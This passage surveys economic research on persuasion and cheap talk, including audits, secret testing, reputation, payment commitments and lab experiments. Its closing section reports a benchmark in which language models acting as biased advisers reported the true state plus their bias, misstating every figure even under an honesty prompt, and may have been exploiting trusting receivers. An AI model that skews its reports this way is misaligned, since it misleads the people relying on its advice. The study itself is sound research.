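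Suppose a sender with a constant bias b announces full disclosure, and the receiver takes every report at face value. The auditor checks that the reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the states are. The action equals the report, so any tampering that passes the audit leaves the average action equal to the average state. As before, the sender's average loss is then the average squared gap between the action and the state, plus b². It is lowest when every report matches its state. Tampering that passes the audit can only reshuffle the reports among the states, which weakens the match, so the sender gains nothing by departing from full disclosure, whatever the size of b.

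For example, a sender with b = 0.1 might swap its reports for two cases with states 0.40 and 0.45. It gains in the first case, where the action rises to 0.45, closer to its ideal of 0.50, but loses more in the second, where the action falls to 0.40, further from its ideal of 0.55. Its average loss rises from 0.0100 to 0.0125. Cheap talk fails because the sender is tempted to raise the average action, and the audit removes that temptation.

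The same argument works for any sender whose responsiveness r is positive. A sender with r = 0.4 would rather announce a policy of silence, but if a regulator made it announce full disclosure, the frequency audit would be enough to keep it honest. If r is negative, the sender wants to give the highest reports to the lowest states, and the audit can't prevent this.

With few reports, the frequencies vary by chance. Lin and Liu therefore also study a sender who observes N cases and has a fixed quota for each message. They show that the results for large populations hold approximately when N is large. A ranking is the simplest quota because it uses each rank exactly once. Lin and Liu mention earlier work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh on advisers who rank several issues.

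In the uniform-quadratic case, the receiver responds to the k-th lowest of N cases with k/(N + 1), the average state at that rank. A sender with any constant bias ranks honestly without an auditor, because it wants the higher actions to go to the higher states. Whatever the size of that bias, the receiver's average loss is 1/(6(N + 1)), which is 0.028 for five cases, 0.008 for 20 and 0.0017 for 100. At b = 0.1, judging each case separately by cheap talk leaves a loss of 0.031, so ranking even five cases is better.

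An audit or a ranking requires the receiver to know how the states are distributed. If a school gives more A's than usual and says that this year's students are unusually good, the receiver can't tell from the grade distribution alone whether the school is telling the truth.

### Why the same audit fails for a used-car seller

Lin and Liu's main example has the same probabilities as the courtroom example. Of 100 used cars, 30 are good, and a buyer is willing to buy a car if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The seller gets 2 for any car she sells, 1 for a good car she keeps and 0 for a bad car she keeps.

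If the seller could commit, she would pass all 30 good cars and 30 of the 70 bad ones, sell all 60 and get a total of 120. But if the buyer sees only that 60 percent of cars pass, the seller can fail the 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones instead. She still sells 60 cars, but she also keeps 30 good ones, so her total rises to 150. A buyer who anticipates this won't trust a pass.

No other policy helps the seller under the audit. If some message led to a sale, at least half the cars with that message would be good, so another message would have to cover mostly bad cars and lead to no sale. The seller would then gain by swapping good cars from the first group with bad ones from the second. She therefore sells nothing and gets 30, the value of keeping the good cars.

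Lin and Liu contrast this seller with a school that gets 2 for placing a strong student, 1 for placing a weak one and 0 for a student without a job. The proportions and the employer's threshold are the same as before. If the school swapped the results of a strong student who passed and a weak one who failed, it would lose 1, so it can still use its best committed policy under the audit.

The seller always wants a sale and the school always wants a placement, so the two don't differ in how they rank the receiver's actions. They differ in how the state affects the benefit of the higher action. A sale is worth 1 more to the seller than keeping the car if the car is good, but 2 more if it is bad. A placement is worth 2 to the school if the student is strong and only 1 if the student is weak. For the buyer and the employer, as for the school, a better state makes the higher action more attractive.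 Economists call such payoffs *supermodular*. For any two states and two actions, a supermodular payoff satisfies

u(high state, high action) + u(low state, low action) ≥ u(high state, low action) + u(low state, high action).

A payoff is submodular if the inequality runs the other way. Lin and Liu prove that the sender can convey no useful information under the audit if its payoff is strictly supermodular, meaning that the two sides are never equal, and the receiver's is submodular. The result also covers the used-car case, where the seller's payoff is strictly submodular and the buyer's is supermodular, because listing the states in reverse order swaps the two properties. When both payoffs are supermodular and the receiver has only two actions, the audit does not reduce the sender's payoff. With more actions, it can. In one of their examples, the sender's best committed policy raises its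 payoff from 0.80 to 0.84 by using two messages that each leave the receiver unsure which of two states is true. The audit allows only one such message, which eliminates the gain.

The prosecutor is a borderline case. A conviction is worth 1 to him whether or not the defendant is guilty, so no swap changes his payoff and every policy passes the test. But he has no reason to prefer the announced policy to a reshuffled one, so I would not rely on this result. If the car seller valued a good car she kept at only 0.01 instead of 1, the audit would still fail completely.

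Lin and Liu also apply the audit to a market in which competing buyers set the price. A seller who could commit would disclose every car's quality and sell every car. With only a frequency audit, she would swap the messages for some of the better cars that sell with those for slightly worse cars that don't, so nothing she can credibly disclose leaves her better off than saying nothing.

### Showing genuine results, but not all of them

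Sometimes the receiver can check a result but can't tell whether the sender is hiding others. Arieli and Stewart, in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who runs all tests in private and then chooses which results to show. The sender can't fake results, and the receiver can see the design of each test whose result is shown.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and a customer adopts it only if the probability of high quality is at least 3/4. A company that could commit would use a test that all high-quality products and a third of low-quality ones pass. The customer would then adopt the product two thirds of the time.

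Suppose instead that the company can secretly repeat the test. With probability 1/2 it can run the test only once, with probability 1/4 twice, with probability 1/8 three times, and so on. If it shows a pass whenever it gets one, half of low-quality products will end up with a pass. The customer's belief after seeing a pass is then only 2/3, so she doesn't adopt the product.

The solution is a stricter test that a low-quality product has only a 20 percent chance of passing on each attempt. With repeated attempts, a third of low-quality products pass at least once, so the customer's belief is 3/4 again. The company gets its full-commitment payoff even though it promises nothing and hides its failures.

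The customer can stop the company from choosing an easier test only if she is willing to reject a product when the company shows a test she didn't expect. Arieli and Stewart prove that, in general, a sender can get its full-commitment payoff if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a "punishing" action that is no better for the sender, in any state, than the actions in the full-commitment solution. Such an action always exists when the sender cares only about which action the receiver takes.

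In their main result, the receiver may distrust unexpected evidence however strong it is. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to rule out any state that a disclosed result rules out, and their sender runs a public experiment before any secret ones. They give an example in which the receiver's action is worth 0 to the sender if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 3 if it is higher.

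If the good state has a prior probability of 1/2, the best committed experiment leaves the receiver believing the state is good with probability 1/3 or 2/3, equally often, and gives the sender 2.5 on average. But when the belief is 1/3, the sender can secretly run a decisive test and show the result only if the state is good, which raises its payoff from 2 to 3. The receiver knows this, so if the sender shows nothing more, the belief falls below 1/3 and the sender gets 0. For some distributions of the number of secret tests, every equilibrium gives the sender less than 2.5, although it can always get 1.5 by fully revealing the state in the public experiment. The prosecutor doesn't have this problem because a "guilty" result already gives him a conviction and an "innocent" result proves innocence, so no further test would help him.

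Secret tests do no harm if the receiver knows how many the sender can run. If the receiver knows that the sender can run three more tests, the sender can run three meaningless ones and show all the results to prove that it has hidden nothing. A complete register of tests should have a similar effect. But Dai and colleagues report that drug companies don't pre-register trials they run after a drug's approval, and that among 4,209 trials due to report results in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9 percent met the one-year deadline.

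### Limiting what the sender knows

A different approach is to fix what the sender learns but let the sender say anything. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, Lyu and Suen (2022) study a sender who publicly chooses an experiment, sees the result in private and then uses cheap talk. Their example is a bank whose clients know it has a research department but can't check whether its advice follows from the research.

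Limiting what the sender learns can work well when the sender has a constant bias b. Suppose it learns only which of n equal intervals contains the state. Its ideal action is then b above that interval's midpoint, and the next midpoint is 1/n higher. It reports honestly if b is at most half that distance, so the largest workable n is 1/(2b), rounded down.

| Bias b | Intervals the sender learns | Receiver's loss | Receiver's loss if the sender knows the state exactly |
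|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0608 |

At b = 0.1, an adviser who knows only the interval is about nine times as useful as one who knows the exact state. The fully informed adviser is tempted to exaggerate slightly, whereas the less informed one would have to exaggerate by a whole interval. The earlier form with three boxes restricted what the adviser could say but not what it knew, so the adviser still misreported near the boundaries. Above b = 1/4, limiting the adviser's knowledge does not help, because no experiment can separate the decision-maker's actions widely enough.

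The receiver has to be confident that the sender hasn't looked more closely, which may be hard to verify. The method is also useless to the prosecutor, who would say "guilty" whatever he had learned. Lyu and Suen note that when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, this game has the same equilibrium outcomes as ordinary cheap talk.

### Reputation and the record behind it

A sender who gives advice repeatedly may stay honest to protect its record. Suppose each new receiver sees every past report and the true state in each case. Receivers trust the sender until its first false report, after which everyone plays the finest cheap-talk equilibrium. By exaggerating once, a sender with a constant bias gains at most b² (for b up to 1). It then loses the residual variance of cheap talk, V, in every later period. If the sender values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff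 now, honesty is worthwhile when

b² ≤ V(δ + δ² + …), or equivalently δ ≥ b²/(b² + V).

| Bias b | Lowest δ at which the sender stays honest |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.92 |

An adviser with a small bias therefore needs very little patience. These figures assume that receivers always learn the true state and notice even tiny exaggerations.

The prosecutor can't use this kind of record to get his full-commitment payoff. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Honestly Dishonest*, show that when receivers see all past reports and states, a sender can achieve optimal persuasion if and only if honest reporting is optimal. The prosecutor's best rule reports some innocent defendants as guilty and others as innocent, and he will follow it only if both reports are equally good for him. Each false "guilty" must therefore lose him future convictions worth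 as much as the one he gains. He gets no net benefit from innocent defendants, so his average conviction rate is at most 30 percent, the same as under full disclosure.

An adviser can do better when the public record of his accuracy is less detailed. According to Best and Quigley's later article, *Persuasion for the long run*, a fully public record often makes costly punishments necessary, even when it measures accuracy perfectly. If the record contains only coarse summary statistics, the adviser can sustain any communication equilibrium he prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including Bayesian persuasion, without these costs.

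For example, suppose the record shows only whether the prosecutor has mislabelled more than 3/7 of innocent defendants over a long series of cases. He can then mislabel up to that share without being penalised for each false label. The judge must not know how much of this allowance is left. If she knew he had used none of it, she would expect him to mislabel the next innocent defendant. In an earlier version, Best and Quigley (2017) propose a "review aggregator" of this kind for online markets and relate it to 2002 legislation on publishing aggregate statistics about financial advice. However, the judge should prefer the detailed record, because with it the prosecutor can do no better than tell the truth.

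Reputation can also work when the receiver is unsure what kind of sender it faces. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) considers an institution that makes regular public announcements and might be a type that mechanically follows a fixed rule. If the institution is almost perfectly patient and receivers consider enough such types possible, earlier results by Fudenberg and Levine imply that reputation can give it about the same payoff as a legal commitment. Those results give little information about how the institution behaves along the way, which the paper studies using both computation and analysis.

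Standard guarantees of this kind assume that receivers see both what the sender knew in the past and what it said. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) studies the case where they see only past messages. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain 2026) studies a similar case without mechanical types, where the sender also never learns what the receiver did, like a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient took the medicine.

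In Jain's model, the receiver divides time into long blocks and sets a quota for each message. Once the sender has used up a message's quota, the receiver treats any further use of it as a different message whose quota has not run out. The sender can then gain only by reshuffling messages, so this procedure can sustain any outcome that passes Lin and Liu's audit. A sender who cares only about the action gets its full-commitment payoff.

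This result depends on the equilibrium concept. Near the end of a block, the receiver sometimes has to take an action that isn't optimal given the message. Jain allows this because the receiver loses little on average. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos require the receiver to act optimally every time, and find that a sender who cares only about the action then does no better with repetition than in one-shot cheap talk. The quotas are therefore more plausible for an organisation that follows written procedures than for a person who decides case by case.

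### Promising payments instead of reports

If a court can verify the state after the decision, the sender can promise to pay a penalty for bad advice. A sender with a constant bias b gains about 2b for each unit by which it pushes the action slightly above the state. If it promises to pay a third party 2b for each unit by which the action exceeds the state, the penalty cancels this gain, so the sender reports honestly and never has to pay.

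Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, analyses promises of payment, which may depend on the verified state and the receiver's action. The money can go to the other party or be "burned", Geffner's term for paying it to an outsider.

The effect of a promised penalty depends on who receives it. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 1 from any sale, and a customer gains 1 from a sound product and loses 1 from a defective one. Thirty percent of products are sound. If the shopkeeper promised to pay an outsider 1.5 for each defective product he sold, he would recommend only sound ones, and the customer would buy 30 percent of the time. If the payment went to the customer instead, she would gain from defective products too and would buy whatever he said.

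The shopkeeper can do better by promising a lottery. He announces that the penalty will apply with probability 4/7, and he privately learns whether it applies before giving his advice. He then recommends a defective product only when there is no penalty, which happens with probability 3/7. His recommendations follow the prosecutor's rule, and he makes a sale 60 percent of the time without paying the penalty. Geffner proves that, with burning alone, the best lottery always gives the sender exactly its Bayesian-persuasion payoff. With two actions, the best lottery is also quick to compute and needs at most two payment schemes, whereas finding the best scheme without a lottery is NP-hard.

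When both parties can promise payments, the result depends on who promises first. If the sender does, the two parties' total payoff is at least what it would be if the receiver ignored all advice and took the single action with the highest total. If the receiver promises first, some equilibrium always maximizes the total, but other equilibria can be worse than without payments. If they promise at the same time, the total can fall below what every equilibrium without payments would give. The receiver should therefore go first if the parties are confident of reaching a good equilibrium, and the sender should go first if they mainly want to avoid a bad one.

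### When the receiver has to learn the rule

A sender may follow a fixed rule that the receiver can't see and must infer from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who learns the true state after each decision and counts how often each message went with each state. The receiver acts as if these frequencies were the true probabilities.

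When the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected loss in round k, compared with a receiver who knows the rule, is at most the sum over all messages of

√(p/k) × ν/d.

Here p is the probability of the message, ν measures how uncertain the state remains after it, and d is the distance between the correct belief and the nearest belief at which the receiver would change her action. The receiver needs about four times as much experience to halve this limit.

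The prosecutor's best rule works particularly badly when unannounced because it puts the judge's belief exactly at her threshold, so d is zero and the formula gives no useful limit. After she learns the truth about 100 defendants labelled "guilty", there is an almost 50 percent chance that fewer than half were guilty, in which case she will acquit the next defendant with that label. The expected conviction rate is about 32 percent instead of 60, and more experience moves it closer to 30. If the prosecutor mislabels 30 percent of innocent defendants instead of 43 percent, the judge more reliably learns to trust the label, and the conviction rate after 100 such cases is about 50 percent.

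Full disclosure is much easier to learn. Each message is sent in only one state, so ν is zero and a single example of each message is enough. A sender with a constant bias therefore loses little by not announcing its rule, provided it follows the rule and the receiver sees the outcomes.

Between these extremes, the sender has to balance hiding information against making the rule easy to learn. Probine and colleagues search for good rules by adjusting a rule step by step in simulations with receivers who are still learning. They apply this method to public safety alerts. The resulting rules use fewer signals than the textbook solution, and people's best responses to those signals are more distinct.

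## What people do in laboratory tests of commitment

The theory assumes that a sender who can commit finds the best rule and that the receiver draws the right conclusion from each message. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reports the most detailed laboratory test of these assumptions, in which 384 New York University students played a version of the courtroom example at different levels of credibility χ.

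### The ball-colour task

Each round began with a random draw from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 if she guessed the ball's colour correctly. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, whatever the ball's actual colour. A receiver with no information should guess blue, and she should switch to red only if the probability of red is at least 1/2.

The rest of the round had three stages:

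1. Before learning the colour, the sender used sliders to set how often each colour would lead to the message "red", the message "blue" or an empty message. The receiver saw these settings.
2. The sender learned the colour and could secretly change the settings for it.
3. The receiver said what she would guess after each possible message.

The message came from the announced settings with probability χ and from the revised settings otherwise. Both players knew χ, which was 0.2, 0.8 or 1. When χ was 1, there was no second stage.

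In three of the six treatments the messages were *unverifiable*, so the sender could call a blue ball "red". In the other three they were *verifiable*, so the sender could either name the ball's true color or send the empty message. Each subject took part in one treatment and kept the same role for 25 paid rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The results come from the last ten rounds, after the subjects had had some practice.

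### What the theory predicts

When messages are unverifiable, more commitment should make them more informative. A fully committed sender should say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, like the prosecutor. At χ = 0.8, the sender should announce a policy that mislabels only 3/8 of blue balls, because a sender who gets to revise will always say "red". Messages can persuade the receiver only if χ is at least 1/2, so at χ = 0.2 they should be worthless.

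With verifiable messages, more commitment should mean less information. A sender who cannot commit will prove that a ball is red whenever it is, so the receiver infers from an empty message that the ball is blue and always learns the color. A sender who can commit does better by hiding some good news. At full commitment (χ = 1), the best policy is to send the empty message for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and to say "blue" for the rest. The receiver's belief in red after an empty message is then 1/2, the same as after "red" in the unverifiable case. Full commitment should therefore produce the same outcome under both rules.

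Fréchette and colleagues measure how much information the messages carry by calculating the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make. The correlation is 1 if the messages always reveal the colour and 0 if they never change the guess. Real receivers' mistakes don't affect this measure, because it uses a hypothetical receiver's guesses.

| Information sent (correlation) | χ = 0.2 | χ = 0.8 | χ = 1 |
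|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved the averages in the predicted direction under both rules. This is good evidence for the theory, because a general taste for honesty or general confusion would not push them in opposite directions. But the correlation rose by only 68 percent of the predicted amount with unverifiable messages, and fell by only 26 percent of the predicted amount with verifiable ones. The evidence for the fall is also weaker, because the drop from 0.85 to 0.77 is statistically significant in only some of the tests in the *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022).

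The clearest failure of the theory is at full commitment, where the two correlations should be equal but were 0.34 and 0.77.

### Senders who ignore their commitment

In the treatments with χ = 0.8, the same person chose settings both before and after learning the colour, so comparing the two choices shows whether senders understood the purpose of the first stage. On average, they did. With unverifiable messages, the correlation was 0.43 for the announced settings and 0.02 for the revised ones. With verifiable messages, it was lower for the announced settings (0.83) than for the revised ones (0.99).

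These averages combine very different people. Fréchette and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the observed strategies at χ = 0.8 into four groups for each rule:

| Type of strategy | Unverifiable: share | Correlation | Verifiable: share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the predicted policy | 46% | 0.51 | 23% | 0.57 |
| Uses commitment but hides too little | – | – | 22% | 0.89 |
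| Commitment-blind | 30% | 0.01 | 33% | 0.94 |
| Mildly averse to lying | 9% | 0.64 | 22% | 0.93 |
| No clear pattern | 15% | 0.20 | – | – |

Slightly under half of the strategies exploited commitment under either rule. About a third were *commitment-blind*: the sender announced the settings that would be best for someone who could not commit. With unverifiable messages, such a sender announces that she will always say "red", and a receiver who sees this should ignore her. With verifiable messages, she announces that she will prove every red ball and leave every blue one blank, so the receiver can always tell the ball's color.

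Commitment blindness therefore lowers the information sent under one rule and raises it under the other, and explaining the gap between 0.34 and 0.77 requires both effects. Aversion to lying doesn't fit because it would raise the information sent under both rules. Generosity doesn't fit either, because a sender who always says "red" earns nothing from a Bayesian receiver and doesn't help her.

Fréchette and colleagues also simulated players who make random mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more by them, and reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated senders chose from strategies that the algorithm had extracted from the same data. The experiment also doesn't show why these senders were blind to commitment. They may have misunderstood the first stage, misjudged the receivers or found it harder to plan for both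 colours than to respond to one.

Senders rarely misreported in the perverse way that can make even an honest official report useless. Among those who had seen a red ball and could revise their settings, the median probability of saying "red" was 1.

### Receivers who understand the rule but apply it roughly

Receivers took account of χ. At χ = 1, receivers who saw the message "red" guessed red 40 percentage points more often when the announced policy implied a probability of red above 1/2 than when it implied one below 1/2. At χ = 0.2 the difference was only 6 points. It should be small there, because the message has probably come from the hidden revision. For the empty message in the verifiable treatments, the difference was 56 points at χ = 1 and 14 points at χ = 0.2.

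The supplement makes the same comparison for senders who announced that they would label at least 95 percent of each colour correctly, which is close to full disclosure. Receivers guessed correctly 67 percent of the time at χ = 0.2, the same as if they had always guessed blue, and 88 percent of the time at χ = 1. They saw nearly the same promise in both cases but relied on it only when it was binding.

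Receivers didn't update like Bayesians. In an extra treatment with full commitment and only two messages, "red" and "blue", receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the evidence put the probability of red above 1/2, and 11 percent of the time when it didn't. When the probability was above 1/2, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" but only 38 percent if it was "blue". In the theory, renaming the messages changes nothing, but some receivers were evidently influenced by the message's name as well as the reporting rule.

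Receivers' mistakes were fairly systematic. In the two-message treatment, 89 percent of receivers made more than 80 percent of their guesses in a way consistent with a personal cutoff, guessing red whenever the probability of red exceeded it. A quarter had cutoffs within 5 percentage points of those of a Bayesian facing the same messages. Others required too much or too little evidence before guessing red.

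For a sender, a population like this is similar to the receiver with an uncertain threshold in the earlier sections, and the best policy again leaves a margin. Fréchette and colleagues estimated how a typical receiver responded and calculated the best policy against that receiver. With unverifiable messages, this policy has a correlation of 0.60, which means mislabelling about 37 percent of blue balls instead of 50 percent. The probability that the ball is red after a "red" message is then 0.57. Even though receivers made mistakes, partial disclosure beat full disclosure, and full disclosure beat saying nothing, as the theory predicts.

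### How much each side contributes

The correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses that receivers actually made separates the two kinds of failure.

| Full commitment | Theory | Information sent | Best against real receivers | Reflected in actual guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Verifiable | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

With unverifiable messages, the senders' policies account for 0.16 of the shortfall from the theory, and the receivers' responses for another 0.12. The senders' failure looks worse when judged against the receivers they faced, because those receivers needed more information than the theory says and the senders gave them less. With verifiable messages, the average sender was close to the best policy, but individual senders may not have chosen it.

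If every sender had responded optimally to the receivers, the gap between the two rules would have been 0.15 instead of 0.43, so most of the gap comes from how senders designed their policies. In theory, banning false statements adds nothing at full commitment, but in the experiment the ban more than doubled the information sent because it made the naive policy an honest one. An institution that wants informative reports therefore has a reason to ban false statements even when the reporting policy is binding.

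Simplifying the task by removing the redundant empty message from the unverifiable treatment raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.41, still below 0.50. Another treatment made persuasion harder by paying the receiver $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, which raised her threshold for guessing red from 1/2 to 3/4. Senders responded by disclosing more, but many still used policies that could persuade a Bayesian receiver at the old threshold but not the new one.

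### Persuasion experiments with simpler tasks

Other experimenters made the sender's job easier by offering a short menu. In pilot sessions for *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (Nguyen 2017), senders chose among six ready-made policies for 16 paid rounds. Receivers behaved as predicted, but senders did not settle on the policy that paid best. Nguyen's main experiment ran for 80 rounds. The working-paper version of *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego 2019) reports that a high fraction of senders in that experiment chose optimally given how receivers behaved, and hid some information in doing so. A short menu alone was evidently not enough for senders to find the best policy, and the pilot may have given them too little experience.

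The working paper also describes a 2018 experiment by Au and Li in which senders chose the receiver's belief directly, so receivers could read the probability instead of updating to work it out. Yet when that probability was exactly 0.5, receivers did what the sender wanted only about half the time, and Nguyen's receivers did the same.

A receiver who puts the probability of red at 0.5 is indifferent between the two guesses, so not guessing red is not a mistake. But if receivers guessed red half the time at that threshold and always when certain the ball was red, the textbook policy in the ball task would lead them to guess red in one third of rounds, the same share as under full disclosure.

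Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov compared persuasion with payment in 2019. Fréchette and colleagues report that senders in that experiment extracted more from receivers by designing information than by offering money, and that the senders' average policy was close to equilibrium. However, the task already included parts of the equilibrium, so the result is little evidence of whether people would find the policy unaided.

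### Free talkers reveal more than they should

The benefit of commitment also depends on what people do without it. In theory, a sender with a large bias and no commitment conveys nothing, but in experiments such senders usually convey some information, which experimenters call *overcommunication*.

The standard demonstration is Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in 2006). The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability. The receiver chose an action from 1 to 9 and wanted it to match the state, while the sender wanted it to be higher than the state by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. When this bias was larger, messages were less informative and receivers relied on them less, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts.

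At a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, so the average state behind a message of "5" should be 5. It was actually 3.25, and the state was 1 in 44 percent of cases. Senders exaggerated, but by amounts that depended on the true state. The variance of the state after this message was about 5.6, compared with 8 with no information. Behaviour showed no clear trend towards equilibrium, even in a session of 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects.

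Extra information from free talk leaves less for a binding policy to add, but it doesn't necessarily make receivers better off. Average payoffs in Cai and Wang's experiment were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. About three quarters of the subjects fitted a recognisable type, such as a sender who tells the truth, a sender who exaggerates to a receiver she thinks is trusting, or a receiver who believes everything. Trusting receivers lost when paired with exaggerating senders, and these losses roughly offset the gains from honest pairs. A binding rule that receivers understand could therefore help them nearly as much as theory predicts, even if it adds less information than predicted.

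In the ball-colour task, the extra information shows up only in a finer measure. At χ = 0.2, senders who saw a blue ball and could revise their settings said "red" only 64 percent of the time, so "red" from a revising sender raised the probability of a red ball from 0.33 to about 0.41. That is too little to change a Bayesian's guess, so the correlation stays at zero. Fréchette and colleagues' second measure picks up the information because it uses beliefs, subtracting the average belief in red when the ball is blue from the average when it is red. With unverifiable messages, this difference was 0.11 at χ = 0.2 and 0.30 at χ = 1, against predictions of 0 and 0.25. Moving from χ = 0.2 to full commitment therefore added 0.19 instead of the predicted 0.25.

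By this measure, fully committed senders sent slightly more information than predicted, but by the correlation they sent much less. Unlike the correlation, this measure counts changes in belief that are too small to affect the guess. It also gives extra weight to the few senders who disclose nearly everything. The correlation is therefore the better guide for someone who has to act on the reports.

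How far overcommunication can substitute for a binding rule depends on its cause. If people simply dislike lying, their candour might survive a change in the stakes. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) tested this explanation in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* by having the same subjects play communication games and report private information in a task with no opponent. In the games, subjects decided in teams of two and exchanged opinions on how to play, which revealed what they expected of the other side.

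Most senders who told the truth about their private information were responding optimally to what they expected the receiver to do, although those expectations were often wrong. Senders' honesty in the task without an opponent barely predicted their honesty in the games. Senders also behaved no differently when they knew that the current round would determine the other side's pay, though they would have if they were being kind. This kind of truthfulness is tactical, so a sender may stop telling the truth once she expects the receiver to act differently.

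Cheap talk can also convey less information than it should in theory. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, report cheap-talk experiments in which senders deceived receivers even when their interests did not conflict. In such cases, a binding reporting rule could add information, even though in theory there is no problem for it to fix.

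## What language models do as biased advisers

Experimenters can also use a language model as the sender and collect thousands of messages at little cost. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models in that role in the uniform-quadratic game. The models disclosed far more than any cheap-talk equilibrium allows, by following a simple rule that nobody had imposed on them.

### The benchmark

Each call to a model was a separate game. The prompt gave the model the true state to six decimal places, its bias b and its preferred action for the receiver, and asked for one short message without an explanation. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. One version of the prompt was neutral, a second told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third told it that accurate and honest communication was important. Every model received the same 200 states under each combination of bias and prompt.

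The researchers fixed the design for the first four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) before collecting data. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). Including two further prompts, described below, they made 39,569 calls. Llama broke the required format in 16.4 percent of its calls, so they excluded it from the pooled results.

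The receiver was a statistical procedure, not a person or another model. For each combination of model, bias and prompt, it divided the 200 state-message pairs into five groups. It used four groups to fit the relationship between the number in a message and the state, then used that relationship to estimate the states in the fifth. Its estimates therefore accounted for each model's reporting habits without using a message's own state to interpret that message.

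The researchers measured information by dividing the states and the receiver's estimates into 20 equal bins and calculating how well one predicted the other. The score ranges from 0, when the messages give no information about the state's bin, to 1, when they always identify it.

| Bias b | Information sent by the models | Information in the finest equilibrium | Models' median loss as senders | Sender's loss under full disclosure | Sender's loss in the finest equilibrium |
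|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0163 | 0.0144 | 0.0496 |

At b = 0.12, the models sent about 4.5 times as much information as the finest equilibrium allows. They sent less information as the bias rose, which the theory predicts, but the score overstates how much the messages worsened. If every estimate were 0.005 too high, one state in ten would land in the next bin, and the score would drop to about 0.89. The losses are easier to interpret. Subtracting b² from the models' loss at b = 0.12 leaves a receiver's loss of about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in equilibrium.

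### State plus bias

The models usually reported the state plus their bias, mostly as a bare number. At b = 0, they reported the state exactly. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. This figure pools all three prompts, so the models must have added the bias even when the prompt said honesty was important. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that using the honesty prompt instead of the payoff prompt made almost no difference.

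A model that reports "state plus b" misstates the state every time. If the state is 0.40 and b is 0.12, the model reports 0.52. A receiver who knows the rule can subtract 0.12 and recover the state exactly. An equilibrium sender with the same bias would report only that the state is between 0.26 and 1, which is true but much less informative. A test that compared each message with the facts would therefore fail the model and pass the equilibrium sender, even though the model is the more useful adviser.

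Even a receiver who took the models' numbers at face value would do better than in equilibrium, because a constant error of b causes a smaller loss than vague messages do. But she needs to know which rule is in use to get the full benefit. Suppose she has learned to subtract 0.04, and the adviser's owner changes its instructions so that its bias becomes 0.12. Her actions are now 0.08 too high, a loss of 0.0064 per decision. If she knows how the states are distributed, she can detect the change without seeing any states, because the average report rises from about 0.54 to 0.62. With 200 messages, this shift is about four times the standard error.

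### Whether the models were honest

The models behaved like senders bound to a fixed reporting rule, although nothing bound them to one. When a receiver subtracts b from every report, a sender can get its preferred action in any single case by reporting the state plus 2b, but the models didn't do this.

That is weak evidence that they would keep to the rule when they could gain by breaking it, because the three prompts didn't specify how the receiver would interpret the message or whether it knew the bias. A sender who expects the receiver to believe any number it hears does best by reporting the state plus b. The models may have been trying to exploit a trusting receiver, as some of Cai and Wang's human senders did. To distinguish this from honesty, an experimenter could tell the model that the receiver subtracts b and see whether its reports rise to the state plus 2b.

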